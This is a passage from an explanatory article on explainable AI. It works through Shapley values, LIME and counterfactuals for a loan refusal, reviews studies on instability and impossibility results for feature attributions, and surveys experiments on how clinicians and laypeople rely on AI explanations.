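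LIME's effects also don't have to add up to the actual score. In the version with quartered weights, g gives Nora about 562 points instead of 560. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of fit produces Shapley values with different weights. Their method, Kernel SHAP, forces g to match the baseline score and the applicant's score exactly. A copy that keeps s of the applicant's n features gets the weight (n − 1) / [C × s × (n − s)], where C is the number of ways to choose s features out of n. Nora's six intermediate combinations get equal weight, and the fitted effects are exactly −40, −50 and −50.

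LIME has helped people find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. It was 94 percent accurate on test data, but LIME showed that one of its predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which had nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

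If the model is strongly nonlinear near a case, even the best simple sum of effects may describe it poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how closely g matches the model on the altered copies and reporting the result to the user. This measure is similar to the local loss that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define. The explanation can also vary between runs because LIME samples the copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

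### The smallest change that reverses the decision

Nora's refusal has two counterfactual explanations that each involve only one change. If her income were no longer low, she would regain the 20 points she lost for low income and the 40 she lost for the combination of low income and debt. Her score would rise to 620, and she would get the loan. Solving only the debt problem would raise her score to 630, which is also enough. Solving only the late payments would raise it to 610, and the bank would still refuse her.

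Income had the smallest Shapley share, yet raising it alone is enough to get the loan approved. Late payments tied for the largest share, but the table of combinations shows that they never affect the decision. The bank refuses people who have both a low income and high debt and approves everyone else.

One cause of the mismatch is that Shapley shares average over situations that aren't Nora's. Income's share of 40 points is the average of the 20 points a low income would take off the score of someone without high debt and the 60 points Nora would regain by raising hers. Another cause is that the pass mark isn't used to compute the shares. If the bank raised the pass mark to 625, raising her income would no longer be enough, but all the shares would stay the same.

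*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives similar examples and also considers applying Shapley values to the decision itself, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. For Nora, income and debt would get half each and late payments nothing. These shares correctly identify the facts that matter, but they would be the same at a bank that refused everyone with either a low income or high debt, where Nora would have to fix both problems rather than only one, as at her own bank.

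Fernández-Loría and colleagues tested this on real loan records from Lending Club, an American lending platform, with a simulated rule that refused anyone whose predicted risk of default was above 23 percent. SHAP identified the same features as most important for two refused loans. For each loan, the researchers also listed every set of features that would reverse the refusal if changed to average values, excluding any set that contained a smaller set that would also reverse it. One loan had 6 such sets and the other had 15, and only one set appeared in both lists.

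These counterfactuals also depended on a reference point. When the replacement values came from similar approved applicants instead of the overall average, the loan amounts no longer looked unusual, and low income became the only explanation for three of the four loans examined.

A computer needs a definition of the smallest change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for an altered case x′ that keeps this sum small:

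λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is the squared gap between the score of the altered case x′ and the target score y′, and d is the distance between x′ and the original case x. The program increases λ until the score of x′ is close enough to y′. It calculates the distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on it, and adding up the results.

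Suppose Nora earns 24,000 dollars a year and needs 30,000 to avoid the low-income penalty. She owes 14,000 and must owe no more than 10,000. If the median absolute deviation is 12,000 for income and 2,000 for debt, the distances are 6,000/12,000 = 0.5 and 4,000/2,000 = 2. The search would recommend a higher income, although the change in debt is smaller in dollars. The scaling reflects how much people vary but doesn't account for how hard a change would be for Nora, who might find it much easier to pay off 4,000 dollars than to get a raise of 6,000.

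Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters, using a model that predicted law students' first-year grades. When they didn't scale the features, the search changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. After scaling, it kept the average at 2.7 and changed the entrance exam score instead. The scaled search also changed the race of every Black student in their examples to white, which showed that the model depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to reach a different result. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

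This search works best when the score changes smoothly, but a tree model's score changes in jumps. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) presents a method for boosted trees that compares the refused person with someone in the training data whom the model accepts. The method leaves features the person can't act on out of its advice but keeps them in the record for auditors.

### What to tell the applicant

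*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) separates the question of what led to a borrower's rejection from the question of how she could improve her chances of approval. Shapley shares answer the first. Nora's late payments lowered her score by 50 points, and she may want to check that the bank's records are right. But if she relied on the shares for advice, she might spend a year rebuilding her payment record, score 610 and be refused again.

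A counterfactual isn't necessarily good advice. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives the example of telling a rejected job applicant that they would have got an interview if they had been three years younger. It also points out that counterfactuals often ignore how one feature affects another, such as the effect of income on savings. Researchers use the term "recourse" for changes that a person can make to get a better outcome. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) defines it as a counterfactual that respects what the person can change and how the features affect each other, and that makes small changes to few features.

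In *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), Cheon, Friedler and Ustun tested whether people can get approved by acting on the factors in refusal letters. They trained models on three public lending datasets and listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores for each refused person. They counted a feature as responsive if the person could get approval by changing only that feature and any others that would necessarily change as a result.

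One test used a simple linear model and data on home equity loans. Of the people the model refused, 41 percent could get approval by changing one feature, 37 percent had to change at least two, and 22 percent couldn't get approval whatever they changed. Yet 77 percent of the SHAP lists and 93 percent of the LIME lists contained no responsive feature. Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, lowered the SHAP figure only to 70 percent. The results varied between datasets. On the largest, 47 percent of SHAP lists for the same type of model had no responsive feature.

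These results show that a list of important features is often useless as advice, not that SHAP and LIME misidentified what lowered the scores. Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by the proportion of possible changes to each one that would lead to approval. In Nora's simplified case, where each problem is either present or absent, income and debt would score 1 and late payments 0. If every feature scored 0, the lender would know that the person needed to change several things at once or had no way to get approval.

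Naming a responsive feature can still mislead someone who doesn't know how to change it. In a more detailed version of one dataset, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 dollars who could get approved by changing income alone only by earning at least 581 dollars less. A letter that named "monthly income" would have led this person to try to earn more. The fault is in the model, since a higher income shouldn't count against a borrower. Nair and colleagues recommend building credit models so that such features can move the predicted risk in only one direction.

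### From shares to a letter

To write a refusal letter, a lender can pick the few shares that lowered the score most and translate each into a standard phrase. Nora's letter could list high debt, late payments and low income. With the 680-point baseline, income would have no share, so the letter would omit low income, one of the two problems she could solve to get the loan.

The ranking also depends on how the lender groups related features. If the model recorded Nora's late payments as two features, such as their number and the amount overdue, each might have a share of −25 and fall below income. Nair and colleagues avoid this by calculating one joint share for closely related features. In their simulated credit card example, three measures of overdue payments had separate shares of 31, 17 and 29 percent of the gap between a refused applicant and the baseline. Their joint share was 76 percent,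 so the letter could start with one clear reason. But grouping makes the reason less specific. As Sudjianto and Burakov note, a lender can't tell from a large share for revolving credit whether to name the balance, the credit limit or the proportion in use.

Language models can turn the shares into a more personal letter. The prompt in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) contains the three features with the largest SHAP values, the person's details, typical values for accepted people, the predicted probability and the threshold. It also includes protected characteristics that the prediction model didn't use, so the language model can vary its explanation according to facts that had no direct part in the decision.

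A more useful letter could list the factors that lowered Nora's score and add that the bank would have approved her if she had earned at least 30,000 dollars or owed no more than 10,000. The statement about approval is also easier to check, because an auditor who can query the model needs to submit only one altered application for each alternative. To check the shares, the auditor needs the baseline and the scores for all eight combinations, or many more for a model of realistic size.

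## Experiments that check explanations against a known answer

An auditor could check Nora's explanation by hand because her bank's whole scoring rule fits in one table. Real models are too complicated for that, so researchers build test cases where they know the right answer in advance and see whether explanation methods find it. Deciding what counts as the right answer is difficult because it could be what the model relied on or what drives the outcome in the world, and these can differ even when the model predicts well.

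### A simulation with 50 features

Cickovic and Serafino published a test of this kind, *Explainability in machine learning*, on the Bank of England's staff blog in June 2026. They generated artificial datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one version and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, similar to real credit and economic data. The outcome was always a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so the weights gave the true order of importance.

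Cickovic and Serafino trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each version. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. The last two methods describe a model as a whole. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies, and permutation importance measures how much accuracy the model loses when one feature's values are shuffled. They repeated the experiment 500 times.

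To compare each ranking with the true one, they used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (the sum of d²) / [n × (n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If a method put nine of ten features in the right order but ranked the most important one last, ρ would be 0.45.

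Every method scored close to 1 when the features were independent, but when they were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and ρ was negative in some runs. In many runs, features among the three most important dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect rose to the top. A lender usually has only one dataset, so it couldn't tell whether its own explanation was one of the accurate ones.

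### True to the model or true to the data

These results don't necessarily mean the methods misdescribed the models, because Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the process that generated the data, not with what each fitted model used. Suppose income affects whether people repay their loans, savings don't, and the two are closely correlated. A model might learn to rely on savings as a substitute for income. An explanation that ranked savings first would then describe the model correctly but count as an error in the simulation.

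This objection probably matters less for the linear regression, which should come close to the true weights given 50,000 rows and mild correlations. Also comparing the explanations with the fitted regression's own weights could have shown how much of the error came from the models and how much from the explanations.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that SHAP itself can be used to answer either question, depending on how it handles the features it hasn't added yet. Interventional SHAP fills them in with values from a reference group, while conditional SHAP averages over people who share the applicant's values for the features already added.

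Suppose a model subtracts 10 points for each standard deviation that a person's income is below average, and ignores savings. Income and savings are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. An applicant is one standard deviation below average on both. Based on savings alone, the applicant's expected income is 0.8 standard deviations below average, so their expected score is 8 points below average. Conditional SHAP therefore gives savings −8 if they are added before income and 0 if they are added after it, for an average of −4.

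| Method | Income | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Conditional SHAP | −6 | −4 | −10 |

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in American health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Conditional SHAP also gave body mass index a share of the credit for predictions, although the model never used it. That would mislead someone who wanted to know what the model had used, but it could help an auditor looking for proxies. Amsterdam's welfare model, for example, had no input for nationality but still treated nationalities differently.

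Two further experiments suggest when to use interventional and conditional SHAP. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a model on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features and set the top ones to average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking, as expected, since changing a feature the model ignores doesn't affect its prediction. In the second, they took real data on 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40, because the model had picked only some genes from each correlated group. A refused borrower needs an explanation that is true to the model, as in the loan experiment.

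Many researchers mistake explanations of a model for evidence about the world, for example about which smartphone features customers prefer. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5 percent did this. In their simulations, explanations often got the direction and relative strength of the true effects right on average but were sometimes badly wrong, even when the model predicted accurately. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features was the most important cause of these errors. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses and testing these by other means.

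### What a feature's share can't reveal

Being true to the model doesn't guarantee that an explanation answers the question someone has about it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a person who sees a feature's share can tell how the model would respond to a change in that feature. Their theorem has four premises:

- Completeness: this is another name for local accuracy, so the shares account for the whole gap between the average baseline score and the person's score.
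- Linearity: if the model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the share it would get if it were the only feature.
- Range: the feature can vary continuously around the person's value, and part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the question is about.
- Flexibility: the type of model can behave in any way the question considers inside that range, and can follow straight-line segments outside it.

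SHAP satisfies the first two premises, and so does integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's slope along a path from the baseline to the case. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the fourth premise.

An invented example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. An applicant earns 30,000 dollars, and the baseline is a person who earns 60,000. Each of three models interpolates linearly between the scores in the table.

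| Model | Score at 30,000 | Score at 36,000 | Score at 60,000 | Income's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 610 | 650 | −50 |
| B | 600 | 590 | 650 | −50 |
| C | 600 | 610 | 700 | −100 |

Under completeness, income's share is the applicant's score minus the baseline score. Models A and B give the same share, but a small raise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. Models A and C respond identically to a small raise but give different shares. This is possible because the share depends on the model's score at 60,000 dollars, which doesn't determine its score at 31,000. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because one can construct A, B and C so that no other feature has any effect.

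The general result concerns any rule for answering such a question from the share. Suppose the rule has to say whether a small raise would increase the score. Its specificity is the lowest probability that it answers correctly for any model where the raise helps, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability for any model where the raise hurts. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

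Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "yes" gives 1 + 0 = 1, so no rule based on the share can guarantee anything better than guessing.

This worst-case result depends on knowing little else about the model. If a bank builds its model so that a higher income can never lower the score, as Nair and colleagues recommend, Model B is impossible. The applicant then knows from the constraint, not from the share, that a raise can't lower their score.

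Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, recorded how the output responded, and tried to predict that response from the explanations. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

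The test of direction may underrate SHAP, because it treated a higher share as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. When a linear model's output rises with income, a below-average income still gets a negative share. A person who also checked whether the income was above or below average would interpret that share correctly. This criticism doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every way of interpreting the share.

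Auditors can still answer several questions. If the model is linear, its weights show the effect of any change. For extremely small changes, the model's slope at the person's own values is enough. For larger ones, an auditor can change the inputs and run the model again. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, an auditor tests whether 5 percent changes in ten features can move the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how quickly the output can change, because otherwise the test could miss a narrow spike between the tested values. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

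In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the doubts to other methods. They start with all the models that could have produced a prediction and remove those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining models are less complex as a group, measured by how well the group can fit random data. By this definition, SHAP isn't informative about decision trees unless the trees are shallow, and counterfactuals aren't informative about smooth functions unless the output's rate of change is limited. They doubt that current methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act without extra information, such as a guarantee that the explanation also holds for similar people.

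Their definition is demanding, however. If a bank truthfully tells Nora that it would approve her with an income of 30,000 dollars, she learns how to get the loan but little about the model as a whole.

### Different methods, different answers

Without a known answer, researchers can still check whether methods agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets. On COMPAS records, which have only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10 percent of the top words. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90,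 but two slope-based methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of almost zero.

Krishna and colleagues asked people who work with these methods how they resolved such conflicts. In 86 percent of the answers, respondents either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

But two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline and treat missing features the same way. Otherwise they measure different things, as in the example with income and savings. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to how a method handles correlated features and how it divides joint effects. It then looks for groups of cases where these choices make no difference. This defence is sound, but it doesn't help a borrower who receives a list of reasons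 without being told which choices the lender made.

### The same method, run twice

That defence doesn't apply when one method gives different explanations of the same prediction. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same model and person, each time filling in missing features from a new random sample of 100 people. In one example, the first run attributed a refusal mainly to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while another attributed it mainly to savings, the checking account and credit history.

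The size of the problem varied, and explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident. For one type of neural network on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the leading feature differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons between runs. Choosing the 100 people more carefully reduced this to 32 percent. On two smaller datasets, the usual leading feature stayed in first place about 96 to 97 percent of the time.

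The larger dataset has only ten features, so the program could try all 1,024 combinations. The instability therefore probably came mainly from which 100 people were sampled, and a lender could reduce it by sampling more. Replacing the sample with a small set of typical profiles also made the runs agree much better. But the top three features then often differed from those calculated with the full training data, so an auditor who checked only for stability would have preferred the less accurate method.

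### Equally accurate models

Explanations can also change when a company replaces one good model with another. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then selected cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. In a slightly smaller set of data, 76.8 percent of pairs disagreed about at least one of the top three features. For some COMPAS defendants, a tree model and the logistic regression both predicted high risk, but prior convictions contributed most to the tree model's prediction and age contributed most to the logistic regression's.

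Both explanations could describe their models accurately, because two models that agree about a defendant may still calculate the result differently and disagree about other people. The finding undermines the idea that the data contain a single reason for the prediction, but it doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed either model. Because many different models can be accurate, a company can even build one that yields innocuous explanations, as work cited by Günther and colleagues has shown.

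When Thackshanaramana retrained a tree model on the same data with a new random seed, the explanations matched perfectly. This is weak evidence of stability, because the software's default settings involve no random sampling, so the retrained model was probably identical. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads found in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that rankings of overall importance were unstable in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

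They also proved that no ranking of closely correlated features can have all of these properties:

- It is faithful to each model.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same after retraining.
- It is complete, meaning that it always ranks one feature above the other.

Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are equally useful for prediction. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful and complete ranking of the features has to put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, so it isn't stable. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with the program Lean.

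The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the shares and report a tie when neither feature is clearly ahead. This reduced reversals to under 1 percent. But if only one of the 25 models refused the applicant, the average also reflects 24 models that had no part in the decision. For a refusal letter, a faithful account of the model the bank used seems better, even if retraining would have changed that account. Averaging is better suited to claims about which features matter in general. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests that comparing models can also help with individual cases. If equally accurate models give very different reasons, it recommends that the company mark the case as uncertain instead of presenting one explanation without qualification.

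### The cost of exact answers

Exact computation would remove the sampling error, but it is often impractical because the number of combinations doubles with every added feature. The Bank of England staff's simulation had 50 features, which give more than 1,000 trillion combinations. Sampling can also be slow. One run by Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours on a graphics processor to explain predictions for 9,000 people. But that is about ten seconds per person, so a lender explaining a single refusal could use a much larger sample.

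Some models have a structure that allows shortcuts in computing SHAP, such as those Tree SHAP uses for decision trees. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that exact SHAP is also feasible for tensor trains, which are models built as a chain of small tables of numbers. For general tensor networks it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a complicated logic puzzle. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) finds that computing SHAP is hard even for some very simple neural networks with a single baseline. For some other models, interventional SHAP is feasible but conditional SHAP is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless one also exists for a great many other problems for which none has been found.

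Conditional SHAP also needs more information about the data. Suppose a program has to compute the average score of people who match an applicant on 20 yes-or-no features. If the features are independent and evenly split, there are about a million equally likely combinations, so a dataset of 50,000 people would probably not contain a match. The program then has to estimate the average from assumptions about how the features vary together. Chen and colleagues assumed a normal distribution and a linear model, and their calculation for the gene data still took six hours on a laptop. They got similar results in seconds by training a different linear model that spread its weights across correlated genes.

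Causal SHAP, another variant, requires a diagram of which features affect which others. Cickovic and Serafino point out that most projects don't have one. A lender that used either variant would give an auditor another set of assumptions to check. Caraker and colleagues also prove that their impossibility result applies to conditional SHAP when correlated features have equal causal effects.

### Grouped features and what-if tests

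One way to keep using shares is to calculate them for groups of related features. In the earlier example, interventional and conditional SHAP disagreed about income and savings, but both gave the pair −10 points. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature shares can't represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but grouped shares can. Cickovic and Serafino also suggest using groups, such as credit behaviour and socioeconomic status, but warn that defining sensible groups can be a research task in itself when many features are correlated. Interventional and conditional SHAP can still disagree about the groups if a feature in one is correlated with features in another.

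A lender can also ask a narrower question, such as whether this bank would have approved this applicant with 5,000 dollars less debt. That question has only one answer, while "Which features mattered most?" has several defensible ones. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task before choosing a method, and Cickovic and Serafino suggest examining how outputs respond to structured changes in the inputs.

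The reporters in Rotterdam ran a what-if test when they changed people's recorded gender. They needed the model file and the rules about which inputs must change together, but not a baseline or a rule for dividing joint effects. Without rules about which inputs must change together, a what-if test can use combinations of inputs that no real person could have, and the model's outputs may be meaningless.

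## What doctors and other users do with an explanation

Even an accurate explanation prevents a mistake only if the reader notices the problem and acts on it. American regulators have relied on clinicians to do this. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the Food and Drug Administration asks developers of medical AI to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Later experiments suggest that explanations often make people agree with a system more, whether it is right or wrong, and help them catch errors only under certain conditions.

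### A trial with deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the regulators' idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant received descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

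The first two cases came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy. The next six came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction. The age-biased model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

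| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

Clinicians who understood the biased model's heat maps could have ignored its predictions and been right about as often as without AI. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the team had expected the fault to be obvious and participants to stop relying on the model. Instead, the participants' accuracy fell, mainly because they diagnosed diseases that the patients didn't have.

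The heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore didn't show that the maps helped, but it doesn't rule out that they recovered more than half of the loss. The participants were also relatively young and answered a web survey instead of treating patients.

### How experiments measure reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines over-reliance as the percentage of an AI's wrong predictions that a person accepts. If the AI is wrong ten times and the person accepts eight of those predictions, over-reliance is 80 percent. Under-reliance means rejecting correct predictions. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones.

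Average accuracy is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. Suppose an AI is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a user accepts 70 percent of its answers without being able to tell which are right. The user is correct in 0.70 × 75 + 0.30 × 25 = 60 cases. If an explanation leads the user to accept 80 percent of the answers, right and wrong alike, the total rises to 0.80 × 75 + 0.20 × 25 = 65. The user is more accurate but misses more of the AI's errors.

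In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice. Others also saw a written explanation, separate assessments based on the photographs and the technical specifications, or both.

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct overall |
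|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Advice, explanations and separate assessments | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The separate assessments seem to have caused most of the drop in how often participants rejected wrong advice. When the two assessments agreed, showing them reduced this rate from 37.5 to 25 percent. Participants apparently took the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its assessments agreed. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes. The written explanations alone made people follow correct advice more often and had no clear effect on how often they rejected wrong advice.

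Another way to measure reliance is to record the user's own answer before showing the advice. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers that the user replaced with the AI's correct one / all cases where the user was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = correct answers that the user kept / all cases where the user was right and the AI was wrong

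In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians on questions about skin diseases. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own. When they were wrong at first and the model was right, they switched to the correct answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3 percent). When they were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 (64.6 percent). Someone who always follows the AI would score 100 percent on the first measure and 0 on the second. The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

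Those averages combine two very different results. Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the model's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Trusting answers with good citations was also generally sensible, since the model was right on 92.9 percent of questions where most of the physicians who rated them saw support, and on 65.8 percent of the others.

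### Six ways to present an explanation

The form of an explanation affects what a user has to do to find a mistake.

| Form | What the user sees | What the user would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked reasons | A short list, such as high debt and late payments | Whether each fact is true and should count |
| Bar chart | A bar for each feature's share of the prediction | Whether the shares make sense, given the baseline |
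| Heat map | Colours over parts of an image | Whether those parts are relevant |
| What-if statement | A change that would have altered the output | Whether the model really gives the new output |
| Similar cases | Past examples, often with the same label as the prediction | Whether examples with other labels are just as similar |
| Generated prose | Sentences that argue for the prediction | Whether they are true and support the conclusion |

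People often like these displays without fully understanding them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists praised bar charts of SHAP values for giving a quick overview, but several found the axes and units unclear until someone explained them. They also wanted the charts to include normal ranges. Many approved of the explanations because they matched clinical experience, which suggests the explanations are plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful to the model.

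*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment in which 118 people who weren't medical experts saw either LIME, another highlighting method or counterfactual ("what-if") images. Those who saw the counterfactual images understood the system better and were more satisfied, but they also trusted it more. In another experiment in the review, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5 percent, a further gain that could be due to chance.

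Similar cases can make a wrong prediction look right. If a program retrieves only examples that share the predicted label, every example will appear to support the prediction. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples adopted correct advice more often than people who saw important features, but were worse at resisting wrong advice. Showing the AI's confidence may work better. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that this significantly improved how well people's reliance matched the AI's correctness, while text explanations made little difference.

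### Written explanations for laypeople and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four displays in one of the largest recent trials. They asked 623 laypeople to decide whether photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, of which the AI classified 10 correctly. The table shows how each display changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

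| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prose from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Prose led to the highest overall accuracy because the AI was usually right, although the overall differences between displays weren't statistically significant. Compared with the confidence figure, prose raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If people kept reacting the same way, prose would give the higher average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time. A company that tested only for average accuracy would therefore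 probably choose the display that makes people most likely to accept the AI's errors.

Laypeople found the prose persuasive even when dermatologists had rated it poor. In one case the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the reason given was that the mole's two halves didn't match. A reader could see the mismatch in the photograph and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

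Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had to name the disease in a photograph. Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, describes expertise as a "firewall", which seems too strong. Without AI, the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5 percent of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. They were somewhat more likely than the doctors to be right only when the AI was right.

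Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the doctors did best with a prediction and no explanation. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points when they saw only the prediction and its confidence, and by 17.7 points with a prose explanation, but this difference could be due to chance.

Experience protected doctors much less against wrong ratings in a mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion*. The researchers told 27 radiologists that they were seeing an AI's ratings, and made the first ten correct to build trust. When later ratings were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

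### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for written explanations. In the study, 101 American radiologists were each given 20 cases. Some worked without help, and the others received output from GPT-4, by now an old model, in the form of a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The diagnosis with reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no help. The single diagnosis raised it by 5 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

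Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30 percent of the time when it came with reasoning, 25 to 31 percent when it came alone, and 63 to 80 percent when it headed a list. These rates come from few cases, since the model was wrong on four of the 20 cases with reasoning, five with a single diagnosis and seven with a list.

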